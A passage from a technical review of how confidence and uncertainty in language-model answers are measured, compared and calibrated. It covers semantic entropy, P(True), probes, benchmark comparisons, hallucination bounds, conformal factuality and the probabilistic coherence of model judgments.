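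In *Why Don't You Know?*, Goloburda, Vashurin and colleagues (2026) compared causes of uncertainty by writing three versions of each of 539 questions. One version had a single right answer, one had several (such as "Name one of the two main factions in the English Civil War"), and one omitted information needed to answer. They tested three models with 8 to 14 billion parameters.

For questions with a single right answer, the best confidence scores combined token probabilities with agreement between samples. For questions with several right answers, scores based only on token probabilities could do better than these combinations. The models' accuracy was similar on both kinds of question, 65% to 69% on the first and 71% to 77% on the second, so a large difference in accuracy did not cause the change in ranking.

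When a question was ambiguous, the models usually chose one interpretation and answered with apparent confidence instead of asking what the user meant. Stated confidence was among the best scores on these questions, especially for the larger models. However, Goloburda and colleagues counted every direct answer to an ambiguous question as wrong, even if it was right under one interpretation. This part of the test therefore measures how well a score identifies questions that need clarifying, rather than how well it predicts whether an answer is true.

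Language models can be overconfident when asked about chance events. When Toney-Wails and Wails (2025), in *Certain but not Probable?*, asked GPT-4.1 to flip a coin, it answered "Heads" with a probability of almost 1. When they asked it to roll a die, it answered "4" with a probability of 0.96, and specifying a fair die lowered this only to 0.92. Both answers are possible results, but anyone who read these probabilities as the chances of the events would be badly misled, since the true values are 0.5 and 0.17.

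### Why a calibrated model still makes mistakes

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) prove that a calibrated base model will make some errors even if its training text contains none.

Their proof connects writing with the task of judging whether a text is valid. Let |V| be the number of valid texts and |E| the number of plausible but wrong ones. Half the items in the judging task come from the training distribution, and half are wrong texts drawn at random. The model counts as judging a text valid if it gives the text a probability above 1/|E|. If it misjudges a share m of the items, then

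error rate when writing ≥ 2m − |V| / |E| − δ

Here δ measures miscalibration. For all the texts whose probability under the model is above 1/|E|, it is the difference between their total probability under the model and under the training distribution.

Suppose the only texts are the 365 possible birthdays of a person the model has no information about. One is valid and 364 are wrong. The model gives each date a probability of 1/365, which is just below the threshold of 1/364, so it classifies them all as invalid. It misclassifies the valid half of the items, so m is 0.5. No text is above the threshold, so δ is zero. The bound is then 1 − 1/364, or 0.997, and the model's actual error rate, 364/365, is also 0.997.

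Kalai and colleagues expect δ to be small after pretraining. If it were large, the model could reduce its training loss by multiplying the probabilities of all texts above the threshold by a single factor. This resembles Nakkiran and colleagues' argument for semantic calibration, but a small δ is a weaker condition that involves only one threshold. A model that always writes "I don't know" would make no errors, but its δ would equal the share of questions that the training text answers, so it would be badly miscalibrated.

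A further result applies to facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays. Let s be the share of the N training examples whose question appears with an answer exactly once. With a probability of at least 99%,

error rate ≥ s − 2 / |E| − (35 + 6 ln N) / √N − δ

where |E| is now the smallest number of wrong answers to any question. If s is 0.20, there are 364 wrong dates and N is 100 million, the bound is about 0.18 − δ. With only 10,000 examples, the third term is 0.90 and the bound tells us nothing.

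The share s matters because it estimates how often a new question will concern something the training text never covered. If a fifth of the examples are about people whose birthdays appear only once, roughly a fifth of new questions will be about people whose birthdays don't appear at all, and a model that answers those questions can only guess. Kalai and colleagues also describe a calibrated method whose error rate is at most about s, so the bound is close to the best that calibration allows.

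Both results assume that the training text contains no errors and that its examples come from the same distribution as the questions people later ask. The result about arbitrary facts also assumes that each question has one right answer, chosen at random and independently of the other answers, and only one way to write it. Kalai and colleagues expect more errors when these conditions fail.

The bounds apply to base models that are close to calibrated. A post-trained model could avoid many of these errors by declining to answer. Kalai and colleagues argue that developers have little reason to encourage this, because nine of the ten popular tests they examined give no credit for "I don't know".

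These results explain why calibrated models make errors, but not why confidence scores fail to detect them. In the birthday example, the model gives each date a probability of 0.27% and is right 0.27% of the time. Its samples would disagree widely, so high semantic entropy would make its errors easy to detect. Repeated errors and false associations are harder to detect because the model puts most of its probability on one wrong answer.

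### How much a score can reveal about correctness

Srey and colleagues prove a limit that applies to any confidence score, however one computes it. Let p be the share of answers that are correct, and let I be the mutual information between the score and correctness. I measures how much knowing the score reduces uncertainty about whether an answer is correct. It is zero if the score is unrelated to correctness, and it can't exceed log 2, or 0.69 nats. Then

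|AUROC − 1/2| ≤ √( I / (2p(1 − p)) )

The proof has two steps. First, the AUROC can differ from one half by at most the distance between the score distributions for correct and wrong answers. This distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to the same set of scores. Second, Pinsker's inequality, a standard result, limits this distance in terms of I.

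If half the answers are correct and I is 0.005 nats, the right-hand side is √(0.005 / 0.5), or 0.1, so the AUROC must lie between 0.4 and 0.6. By the same formula, an AUROC of 0.8 requires at least 0.045 nats. The proof assumes continuous scores with no ties, but discrete semantic entropy often gives many answers the same score.

A small I guarantees a poor ranking, but the ranking can also be poor when I is large. Suppose half the answers are correct and have middling scores, while the wrong answers are split equally between very high and very low scores. The score then determines exactly which answers are correct, so I has its maximum value of 0.69 nats, but the AUROC is 0.5.

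Srey and colleagues also prove that token entropy can carry almost no information about correctness. Suppose a model writes "The capital is Canberra" half the time and "The capital is Sydney" the other half. Whichever city it writes, the entropy is log 2 at the city's name and zero at every other token, so both answers get the same score although only one is true. The proof shows that such distributions exist, but not that real models have them on most questions. In practice, entropy is useful partly because it tends to be higher on questions that the model gets wrong.

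A score's usefulness varies a lot between models and question sets. The table gives AUROC for four scores that Srey and colleagues tested on TriviaQA and on PopQA, which has many questions about obscure subjects.

| Score | Qwen3-4B, TriviaQA | Qwen3-4B, PopQA | Ministral-3-8B, TriviaQA | Ministral-3-8B, PopQA | Gemma-2-9B, TriviaQA | Gemma-2-9B, PopQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sequence probability | 0.74 | 0.33 | 0.83 | 0.87 | 0.71 | 0.68 |
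| P(True) | 0.63 | 0.84 | 0.63 | 0.69 | 0.60 | 0.82 |
| Stated confidence | 0.83 | 0.82 | 0.65 | 0.88 | 0.59 | 0.48 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.50 | 0.37 | 0.55 | 0.61 | 0.41 | 0.53 |

Semantic entropy does far worse here than in most other tests, so some of these differences may come from how the researchers implemented it. But the ranking of the other scores also changes from column to column.

Srey and colleagues attribute this instability to scores that carry little information about correctness. That may explain AUROCs near 0.5, but not the 0.33 for sequence probability with Qwen3-4B on PopQA. A score that ranks answers backwards is informative, because reversing it would give an AUROC of 0.67. The problem in that case is that nobody could know to reverse it without first checking some answers.

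## Which methods do best, and how far can the comparisons be trusted?

A paper that proposes a confidence score usually tests it with its own choice of models, questions and grading method, so results from different papers are hard to compare. A few studies have instead compared many scores on the same answers.

### Short and long answers

Vashurin, Fadeeva and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking Uncertainty Quantification Methods for Large Language Models with LM-Polygraph*, compared nearly 30 scores on question answering, translation and summarisation. Their measure, the prediction rejection ratio, discards the least confident outputs first and tracks the average quality of the rest. If A is the area under the resulting curve, then

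ratio = (A for the score − A for a random order) / (A for a perfect order − A for a random order)

A perfect order gets 1, a random one gets 0, and one that is worse than random gets a negative value. The measure doesn't require a cut-off between right and wrong, so it suits translations that are only partly right.

The table gives this ratio by output length for two base models, Mistral 7B and Stable LM 2 12B. The average similarity between samples is Lin and colleagues' score, computed with an entailment model.

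| Score | 1–2 characters | 7–24 | 86–138 | 211–1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sequence probability | 0.71 | 0.67 | 0.54 | 0.26 |
| Claim-conditioned probability | 0.59 | 0.62 | 0.56 | 0.36 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.64 | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.44 |
| Average similarity between samples | 0.64 | 0.74 | 0.77 | 0.63 |
| P(True) | −0.05 | −0.51 | −0.37 | −0.03 |

Sequence probability did best on the shortest outputs and fell far behind on the longest. But the columns also differ in the type of task, since the shortest outputs are probably letters chosen on a multiple-choice test and the longest are solutions, translations and summaries.

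The ranking of methods also changed with the task when Vashurin and colleagues used only the text output of instruction-trained models, including GPT-4o mini. Agreement between samples beat P(True) and stated confidence on trivia and on questions about a passage, but stated confidence did best on multiple-choice questions.

### Sixteen methods on 17 question sets

OpenHalDet, the 2026 benchmark by Li and colleagues, adds newer models and tasks such as programming and choosing software tools. All the methods scored the same answers, which GPT-4o mini had marked right or wrong. The table gives the average AUROC of seven of the scores over the 17 sets.

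| Score | Llama-3.2-3B | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length-normalised likelihood | 0.66 | 0.73 | 0.65 | 0.69 |
| Self-evaluation, similar to P(True) | 0.67 | 0.70 | 0.72 | 0.71 |
| Stated confidence | 0.58 | 0.64 | 0.60 | 0.62 |
| SelfCheckGPT, contradiction check | 0.68 | 0.70 | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.62 | 0.60 | 0.59 | 0.58 |
| Azaria and Mitchell's probe | 0.75 | 0.78 | 0.76 | 0.73 |
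| Contrast-consistent search | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.60 | 0.60 |

Azaria and Mitchell's probe had the highest average of these seven for every model. But it was trained on 60% of the labelled answers in each set and tested on answers from the same set, which gave it an advantage over the scores that used no training. Contrast-consistent search, which also uses hidden states but learns its direction without labels, was near the bottom. Access to labels therefore seems to help much more than access to hidden states.

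A smaller run, which Li and colleagues did to measure costs, supports this. It used at most 100 answers from each of four sets, leaving about 60 per set for training. With Llama-3.2-3B, the probe's average AUROC was 0.58, below the 0.77 of the length-normalised likelihood. In the full test on the same four sets, the probe did better, averaging 0.72 against 0.67 for the likelihood. The small run's figures are rough because it had only about 20 test answers per set.

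Self-evaluation was the best untrained score in the table for both Qwen models, although P(True) was worse than random in LM-Polygraph. One likely reason for the difference is that the LM-Polygraph models were base models. Another is that the model can write an assessment before its verdict with OpenHalDet's prompt, whereas it gives the verdict at once with the usual P(True) prompt.

Some individual results rest on very little data. On HotpotQA with Qwen3-8B, self-evaluation has an AUROC of 0.97 and length-normalised likelihood has 0.53. Every AUROC reported for that model and question set is a multiple of 1/128, which suggests the test set contained only 64 pairs of a right and a wrong answer, the number that eight right and eight wrong answers would give.

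OpenHalDet may also overstate how well some methods do. Li and colleagues say they apply a common rule for the direction of each score, and none of their reported AUROCs falls below 0.50, even for methods close to chance. If the rule reverses scores that rank answers backwards, a method with an AUROC of 0.40 would be reported as 0.60.

### Ranking and calibration together

Srey and colleagues report both AUROC and ECE on SciQ, a set of science questions. EigenScore measures the spread of hidden states across several sampled answers.

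| Score | Qwen3-4B, AUROC | Qwen3-4B, ECE | Ministral-3-8B, AUROC | Ministral-3-8B, ECE | Gemma-2-9B, AUROC | Gemma-2-9B, ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sequence probability | 0.70 | 0.56 | 0.74 | 0.42 | 0.73 | 0.39 |
| P(True) | 0.51 | 0.42 | 0.50 | 0.17 | 0.48 | 0.38 |
| Stated confidence | 0.63 | 0.57 | 0.70 | 0.58 | 0.64 | 0.44 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.44 | 0.51 | 0.46 | 0.57 | 0.49 | 0.39 |
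| EigenScore | 0.69 | 0.42 | 0.81 | 0.07 | 0.70 | 0.14 |

Sequence probability ranked answers fairly well for all three models, but its values were far from the actual accuracy. The calibration errors of the last two scores are harder to interpret because neither score is a probability, so the error depends on the method used to convert it to a number between 0 and 1. EigenScore did well here but averaged only 0.61 to 0.65 in OpenHalDet.

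Müller, Popovič and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails*, collected 685,000 long answers to scientific and mathematical questions from 12 post-trained models, some of which reason at length before answering. They compared the calibration of stated confidence, P(True), claim-conditioned probability (CCP) and the share of ten sampled answers that agree. Only the last was well calibrated. Stated confidence was nearly always high, and P(True) was close to 1 for many models whether or not the answer was right.

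CCP was among the best scores for question answering in LM-Polygraph, but in Müller and colleagues' study it was almost always near zero, mainly because the answers were long, which also lowers sequence probability. Müller and colleagues multiplied the values for every word in an answer, and answers averaged between 286 and 2,403 tokens, depending on the question set. Fadeeva and colleagues designed CCP for single claims, so the study did not test its intended use.

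Part of the good result for agreement follows from the design. On multiple-choice questions, the model judged each option separately ten times as correct or incorrect, and the confidence in a judgement was the share of the ten that agreed with it. If the judgements split nine to one, exactly one side is right, so the accuracies at 0.9 and 0.1 must add up to 100%. At an even split, accuracy must be 50%. The questions with numerical answers are better evidence because samples can disagree in many ways, and agreement was well calibrated there too.

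This still seems to conflict with Nakkiran and colleagues' tests, in which post-trained models that reasoned were underconfident on easy mathematics and overconfident on hard problems. The conflict may be smaller than it looks, because Müller and colleagues mainly report the correlation between confidence and accuracy, which can be high even when accuracy is always above or always below confidence.

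### Asking other models

Agreement between samples fails when a model repeats the same wrong answer. Hamidieh, Thost and colleagues (2026), in *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification*, therefore compare a model's answers with those of other models. They compute

- **W**, the average difference in meaning between two answers from the same model
- **B**, the average difference between that model's answers and the answers from the whole group of models

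B measures total uncertainty, and B − W measures the part that comes from disagreement between models. Suppose a model always answers "Sydney", so W is 0. If three quarters of the group's answers are "Canberra" and the rest are "Sydney", B is 0.75.

Hamidieh and colleagues tested five models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on ten tasks. They drew two answers from each model to compute B and ten from one model to compute W, so both scores used ten answers. B had a higher average AUROC than W on every task. The gain was 0.15 on HotpotQA but smaller on TruthfulQA and school mathematics. For Mistral-7B, B averaged 0.72, and the best of the other methods tested averaged 0.64.

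B helped even when the comparison model was less than half the size of the one being checked, so its benefit can't come only from the other models knowing more. Disagreement between models is less useful when a question has many good answers. When summarizing news, for example, models often differed because they had written different but acceptable summaries.

### How the grading can choose the winner

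These comparisons also depend on how researchers decide which answers are right. Vashurin and colleagues graded summaries with ROUGE-L, which measures shared wording with a reference text, and with AlignScore, which uses a language model to compare the two texts. A score related to Holtzman and colleagues' probability ratio did far better than every other score under ROUGE-L, but the sampling methods did best under AlignScore. ROUGE-L is probably less reliable, because it would give "Canberra is not the capital of Australia" a high score against "Canberra is the capital of Australia".

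A model used as a grader can be biased towards some methods. On translation, no score was clearly best under COMET, a measure of translation quality, but scores that use an entailment model to compare samples were clearly best under AlignScore. AlignScore compares text in a similar way, so it may share some of the entailment model's mistakes, which would favour those scores.

Answer length can create a good result from nothing. Suppose a model gives 100 answers, 50 short and 50 long, and all of them are right. A grader that dislikes extra words marks 40 of the long ones wrong. A confidence score that only prefers short answers then has an AUROC of

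(50/60) × 1 + (10/60) × 0.5 ≈ 0.92

although there are no real errors to find. The sequence probability also prefers short answers, and Santilli and colleagues' comparison of graders showed the same problem in real evaluations.

### Why semantic entropy gets such different results

On TriviaQA, semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.83 in Kuhn and colleagues' paper, 0.71 to 0.79 in OpenHalDet's four main models, and 0.41 to 0.55 in the three models discussed earlier from Srey and colleagues' paper. Both the models and the implementations of semantic entropy differ between the papers.

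OpenHalDet uses a different entailment model and five samples instead of the usual ten. It also weights each sample by its sequence probability. Farquhar and colleagues normalised these probabilities for length, but Li and colleagues describe no such step. Without length normalisation, one sample can get almost all the weight when answers are long. Suppose five solutions reach five different results, with log-probabilities of −40, −45, −50, −52 and −60. The first solution gets 99.3% of the weight, and the semantic entropy is 0.04 nats. With equal weights it would be 1.61 nats, the highest possible value for five samples.

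The mathematics results fit this explanation. Semantic entropy averaged between 0.51 and 0.62 on the two mathematics sets, depending on the model. Comparing the wording of the same samples gave 0.69 to 0.82, so the samples contained useful information that the entropy calculation lost. The grouping step may have lost some of it too, because two solutions with the same result seldom imply each other line by line.

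On short answers, what a method measures matters more. With Llama-3.1-8B on TriviaQA, semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.71, while SelfCheckGPT's contradiction check reached 0.92 with the same five samples. The contradiction check scores the answer being graded, whereas semantic entropy scores only the question.

Too few samples or random grouping errors would only push the AUROC towards 0.50, so they don't explain results below 0.50, like some of those from Srey and colleagues. In those cases, entropy must have been higher for right answers than for wrong ones. This could happen if a model words its right answers in more varied ways and the program fails to group them, or if the model repeats its wrong answers more consistently. EigenScore had an AUROC of 0.71 to 0.81 on TriviaQA for the same three models, so a fault in the grouping or the entropy calculation is more likely than uninformative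 samples.

Other methods also changed when researchers reimplemented them. Kossen and colleagues trained their semantic entropy probes to predict the spread of a model's samples. Li and colleagues describe a probe with the same name that learns from answers marked right or wrong, so its results don't test the original idea. Semantic entropy's poor averages in 2026 are therefore evidence that it is easy to implement badly, but only weak evidence that the method has stopped working.

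### What is known about stronger models

Most of these comparisons use open models with fewer than 15 billion parameters. The largest model in Müller and colleagues' study, gpt-oss-120b, has 120 billion. Li and colleagues also ran Llama-3.3-70B on seven of their sets. On TriviaQA, Azaria and Mitchell's probe had an AUROC of 0.87, self-evaluation 0.86, stated confidence 0.80, length-normalised likelihood 0.79 and semantic entropy 0.70.

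Hamidieh and colleagues tested two closed models, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, on the hard factual questions of SimpleQA. For GPT-4o, comparing answers across models gave an AUROC of 0.70, while measuring agreement between its own samples gave 0.59. For Claude, the figures were 0.58 and 0.53, so neither method was much use. None of the five benchmarks covers the best models available in late 2026, which are well ahead of both.

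The ranking of methods may not carry over to other models, because how a developer trains a model can matter as much as its size. When Müller and colleagues measured the probability of each letter in multiple-choice questions, many instruction-trained models assigned nearly all the probability to one option. Among reasoning models, gpt-oss and Mistral's Magistral did the same, but Qwen3 and two models trained from DeepSeek-R1 assigned more to the alternatives. Müller and colleagues suspect that differences in training explain this, but the developers haven't published enough detail to check.

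### What each method requires

The last column gives the time Li and colleagues needed to score up to 100 answers from Llama-3.2-3B on one graphics processor, averaged over four question sets.

| Method | Access | Labelled answers | Extra model calls per answer | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities | Token probabilities | No | 0 | 4.5 s |
| Stated confidence | Text | No | 0 or 1 | 11 s |
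| P(True) or self-evaluation | Probability of the verdict | No | 1 | 174 s |
| Agreement between samples | Text | No | 5 to 10 | about 440 s |
| Semantic entropy | Text, or text and token probabilities | No | 5 to 10 | 444 s |
| Probe on hidden states | Open weights | Yes | 0 | 4.6 s |
| Disagreement between models | Text from several models | No | about 10 | – |

Self-evaluation was slow because the model wrote an average of 68 tokens before its verdict. The usual form of P(True) uses the probability of a single token and should be much faster. The times also depend on what the researchers had already stored. Duan and colleagues' method is listed at 5.1 seconds, although it needs the same five samples as methods listed at about 440 seconds.

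Sampling can take more computation than the table suggests. Müller and colleagues drew 40 long responses for every multiple-choice question, ten for each of the four options. Methods that compare meanings also have to run an entailment model or another language model on the samples.

With a closed model, a user can always sample more answers or ask for a stated confidence, but can't train a probe on its hidden states. Access to token probabilities depends on the provider, which may return none or only a few alternatives per token, as OpenAI did in Fadeeva and colleagues' tests. Discrete semantic entropy doesn't need token probabilities because it counts samples. P(True) can also be estimated without them by asking for the verdict several times and taking the share of "True" replies, although each repetition is another model call.

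## How can a score be turned into a probability that a user can rely on?

A user deciding whether to act on an answer needs to know how often answers with the same score are correct. The usual way to estimate this is to collect answers from the model, mark each one correct or incorrect, and fit a function that converts a score into the probability that the answer is correct.

### Fitting scores to labelled answers

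Platt scaling fits an S-shaped curve. If s is the score, the probability is

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−(a × s + b)))

where a and b are the two numbers that give the labelled answers the lowest average log loss. Isotonic regression assumes only that a higher score never means a lower probability. It sorts the answers by score and starts with a value of 1 for each right answer and 0 for each wrong one. Wherever a value is higher than the next one up, it replaces both with their average, and it repeats this until the values never fall.

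If we divide all the scores of the ten invented answers used earlier to explain calibration by ten, they still rank the answers well, but every score is far too low. Platt scaling on these lower scores gives a ≈ 88 and b ≈ −5.9.

| Score | Outcome | Platt scaling | Isotonic regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.095 | right | 0.92 | 1.00 |
| 0.090 | right | 0.88 | 1.00 |
| 0.090 | right | 0.88 | 1.00 |
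| 0.085 | wrong | 0.82 | 0.67 |
| 0.080 | right | 0.75 | 0.67 |
| 0.070 | right | 0.55 | 0.67 |
| 0.065 | wrong | 0.44 | 0.50 |
| 0.060 | right | 0.34 | 0.50 |
| 0.055 | wrong | 0.25 | 0.00 |
| 0.050 | wrong | 0.18 | 0.00 |

Both sets of probabilities average 0.60, which is the share of right answers. Isotonic regression is more flexible, but here it assigns a probability of 1 based on three right answers, so it needs many more labels than this example has.

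Neither method can add information that the score lacks, because two answers with the same score always get the same probability. If the score has nothing to do with correctness, the best either method can do is give every answer a probability of 0.60. The limit that mutual information places on the scores' AUROC therefore also applies to the fitted probabilities.

Srey and colleagues use a small neural network for the same job and call the method Truth AnChoring. Its only input is the score, which passes through three hidden layers of 32 units each. Training minimises the log loss plus a term that rewards ranking right answers above wrong ones. These are some of the results:

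| Score, model and question set | ECE before | ECE after | AUROC before | AUROC after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sequence probability, Gemma-2-9B, TriviaQA | 0.32 | 0.11 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| P(True), Qwen3-4B, SciQ | 0.42 | 0.02 | 0.51 | 0.55 |
| Semantic entropy, Qwen3-4B, SciQ | 0.51 | 0.05 | 0.44 | 0.69 |
| Sequence probability, Qwen3-4B, PopQA | 0.80 | 0.06 | 0.33 | 0.69 |
| Stated confidence, Qwen3-4B, PopQA | 0.21 | 0.28 | 0.82 | 0.82 |

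Calibration improved in most cases, but not in the last row. In the P(True) row, the ECE is low, but the probabilities still hardly separate right answers from wrong ones.

The large gains in AUROC are consistent with the point about information. The network's output doesn't have to rise with the score, so it can reverse a backwards ranking, such as that of the sequence probabilities on PopQA. To improve a ranking that is weak but not backwards, the network needs another input. When Srey and colleagues gave it two different scores together, AUROC often rose noticeably.

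A few labelled answers can improve calibration. With Ministral-3-8B on TriviaQA, eight labelled answers lowered the ECE by 0.12 on average over ten scores, compared with 0.17 for the full training set. But AUROC fell by 0.07 with eight labels and by about 0.01 with 32.

Srey and colleagues also tested the method with some of the labels corrupted. On SciQ, it still lowered the ECE by 0.24 with 30% of the labels corrupted, compared with 0.27 with clean labels. On TriviaQA, the ECE improved more with half the labels corrupted (by 0.23) than with clean ones, which can't be a real benefit. If corrupting a label means flipping it, flipping half of them leaves no information in the labels, and the network does best by giving every answer a score of about 0.5. Those scores look well calibrated wherever the model is right about half the time. On PopQA, corrupting half the labels cut the improvement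 from 0.22 to 0.06.

The fitted function also depends on the questions. A network trained on TriviaQA lowered the average ECE on PopQA by 0.09, less than half the improvement from training on PopQA itself. PopQA asks about more obscure subjects, so an answer with the same score may be less likely to be correct.

### Deleting claims until the rest are probably all true

For a long answer, a user may want an assurance about the whole text. Mohri and Hashimoto (2024), in *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees*, provide one by deleting doubtful claims:

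1. Collect n questions, have the model answer them, split each answer into claims and label every claim true or false.
2. Give each claim a confidence score, such as the number of other sampled answers that contain it.
3. For each answer, find the lowest threshold that would remove all its false claims.
4. Sort these n thresholds from lowest to highest and take the one in position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, where α is the acceptable chance of error.
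5. For a new question, delete every claim that scores below this threshold and merge the rest into a shorter answer.

Suppose there are nine labelled answers, and the thresholds they need are 0.10, 0.15, 0.22, 0.30, 0.35, 0.41, 0.48, 0.60 and 0.85. If α is 0.2, the position is 10 × 0.8 = 8, so the program keeps claims that score at least 0.60. The guarantee is

P(every claim kept is true) ≥ 1 − α

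If the new question comes from the same source as the labelled ones, the threshold it needs is equally likely to take any of the ten places in the combined ranking. The chance that it is no higher than the eighth-lowest labelled threshold is therefore 8/10. This holds even if the scores are poor, but the program then has to delete more claims.

A 95% guarantee (α = 0.05) needs at least 19 labelled answers. With only nine, the position would be the tenth, which does not exist, so the only safe choice is to delete everything.

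Mohri and Hashimoto tested the method on GPT-4's answers to 50 prompts from each of three sets, and labelled the claims by hand. Only about a quarter of the original biographies were free of false claims, and raising this to about 80% required removing around half of the claims. For Google search questions, removing about a quarter of the claims raised the share of fully correct answers by about 15 percentage points. For mathematical problems, removing only about 10% of the claims gave the same increase. In a biography of the journalist Michael Valpy, the method removed his date and place of birth but kept his career at *The Globe and Mail*.

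The guarantee is an average over possible sets of labelled answers as well as over new questions, so a user who relies on one small labelled set could get a threshold that performs noticeably worse than promised. When Mohri and Hashimoto repeatedly chose a threshold on half of the answers and tested it on the rest, the share of correct answers had a standard deviation of about 0.09, although some of that variation comes from testing on only 25 answers.

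### When new questions differ from the labelled ones

The guarantee assumes exchangeability, which means that swapping the new question with any labelled one would not change the statistics. In *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when this assumption fails, using models that answered with a reference text in the prompt. When the labelled claims came from GPT-4 and the new answers from Qwen3-4B, the share of fully correct answers could fall below the target, most of all in mathematics. The share also dropped sharply when they replaced some true claims in the new answers with plausible false ones.

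Adding false claims to the labelled answers in the same proportion brought the share back up to the target but left many more answers empty. An empty answer counts as correct because it contains no false claims, so Chen and colleagues recommend also reporting how many answers are not empty.

Even for the same model, labelled answers can stop representing its output if its settings change. *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift* (2026) reports that, in tests on eight small models, changing the temperature or the level of quantization (storing the model's weights with fewer bits) could make related conformal methods unreliable.

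An average guarantee can also hide large differences between kinds of question. Suppose 90% of questions are about famous people and 10% about obscure ones. If the filtered answers are fully correct for 95% of the questions about famous people and 45% of those about obscure ones, they meet a 90% guarantee overall. Cherian, Gibbs and Candès (2024), in *Large language model validity via enhanced conformal prediction methods*, found this kind of variation in GPT-3.5 biographies between people whose Wikipedia pages had many views and people whose pages had few.

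One remedy is to let the threshold depend on features of the question, so that the guarantee holds separately within each group of questions chosen in advance. The program then keeps more claims about popular subjects and fewer about rare ones. The guarantee can't extend to every individual question without strong assumptions about the data.

Cherian and colleagues also let the guarantee vary between answers. When GPT-3.5 answered a question about how often people need a shingles vaccine, a 90% guarantee required deleting almost the whole reply. Their method instead kept nearly all of it and reported a 63% chance that it contained no false claims. Across a set of medical questions, the reported chances ranged from 50% to 85% and closely matched how often the answers were correct. An answer counted as correct if a language model judged that the reference answer supported every claim in it.

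*Multicalibration for Confidence Scoring in LLMs* (2024) and *Multi-group Uncertainty Quantification for Long-form Text Generation* (2024) apply the same idea to the score of a single answer or claim. They require the score to be calibrated within each of several groups, which may overlap. An algorithm finds a group and a score level where confidence differs from accuracy, corrects the scores there, and repeats until no large gap is left. This would fix the earlier example, in which the same score was too low for geography and too high for sport, but only if someone had defined geography and sport as separate groups.

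### Do the numbers obey the rules of probability?

The probabilities of related claims must be consistent. The probabilities of a claim and its negation must add up to 1, and "A and B" can't be more probable than A alone. Calibration on a set of answers doesn't ensure either condition. A fitted function that gives every claim 0.60 would give 0.60 to both "Canberra is the capital of Australia" and "Canberra is not the capital of Australia".

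Some probes on hidden states fail this test badly. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) report in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* that adding negated sentences to a set of common facts lowered the accuracy of Azaria and Mitchell's probe from over 80% to between 40% and 60%. A probe that classifies both a sentence and its negation as true can't be measuring the probability of either.

Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad object to building the rule into a probe. A model may have no support for either a statement about an invented city or its negation, and they argue that a probe should be able to indicate this instead of dividing a total of 1 between true and false. The rule still applies to probabilities, but support for a claim is a different quantity. A probability of 0.5 for each sentence would satisfy the rule without showing whether the model had balanced evidence or none. They add that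 a probe's output of 0.5 may mean that the model is uncertain or only that the probe is poor.

In *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models* (2024), an early test of stated probabilities, Zhu and Griffiths also found that models often broke the rules of probability, in ways that resemble people's systematic errors.

More recent models pass the simplest checks. Potash (2026), in *Latent Coherence*, asked seven models for the probabilities of all the possible states of some unknown, in separate conversations, and the typical total was within 0.02 of 1. He then tested a harder rule, the law of total probability. In one of his examples, several sources have reported on whether a factory will close, and the model must judge from past reports whether one of them, a newspaper, is careful or careless. The correct probabilities are

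P(closes) = P(careful) × P(closes if careful) + P(careless) × P(closes if careless)

= 0.258 × 0.114 + 0.742 × 0.374 ≈ 0.307

Potash asked for each of these probabilities separately and compared the model's direct answer with the total calculated from its other answers. The table gives the average gap in log-odds, log(p / (1 − p)). A gap of 0.8 is about the distance between 40% and 60%. In the last two columns, the prompt described the evidence in words such as "usually" instead of numbers.

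| Model | All questions | Diagnosing one fault | Claims with several parts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.08 | 0.04 | 0.16 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.12 | 0.06 | 0.23 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 0.15 | 0.09 | 0.31 |
| Grok 4.7 | 0.21 | 0.09 | 0.37 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.26 | 0.08 | 0.64 |
| GLM 5.3 | 0.26 | 0.28 | 0.44 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0.37 | 0.11 | 0.80 |

The first two models were off by less than 2 percentage points on average. Every model did worst on claims that are true only if all their parts are true. When asked directly about such claims, Haiku tended to give a higher probability than its other answers implied, while Gemini tended to give a lower one.

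Incoherence can serve as a warning sign, because measuring it doesn't require knowing the truth. When the gap between the direct answer and the calculated total was above 0.5, the direct answers were 2.2 to 4.8 times as far from the correct probability as when it was at most 0.1. Part of this is guaranteed, since two numbers that disagree can't both be right. But the gap doesn't show which one is wrong, and the calculated total was closer to the truth less than half the time. A model can also be coherent and wrong, for instance if it gives a probability of 0.9 that Sydney is Australia's capital and 0.1 that it isn't. Potash put all the evidence in the prompt, so his results concern reasoning from evidence, not recall of facts.

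Coherence also limits what a user can do with the scores of single claims. Suppose a biography contains ten claims, each with a 90% chance of being true. If the errors were independent, the chance that all ten are true would be 0.9¹⁰, or 0.35. But Chakrabarti found that false claims tend to follow other false claims, so the errors aren't independent. If all ten claims were always true or false together, the chance would be 0.90. If every such biography had exactly one false claim, it would be zero. A user can't tell from the ten scores alone where in that range the chance lies. Conformal factuality avoids the problem because it counts whole answers as right or wrong instead of multiplying the claims' probabilities.

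### Is any of these numbers the model's degree of belief?

Philosophers call a degree of belief a credence. Herrmann and Levinstein propose four standards for deciding whether something inside a model deserves to be called a belief:

- **Accuracy:** it is mostly right about matters on which we would expect the model to have true beliefs.
- **Coherence:** it roughly obeys logic and the rules of probability, and rewording a sentence doesn't change it.
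- **Uniformity:** the same method of reading it works across subjects.
- **Use:** the model relies on it in deciding what to output.

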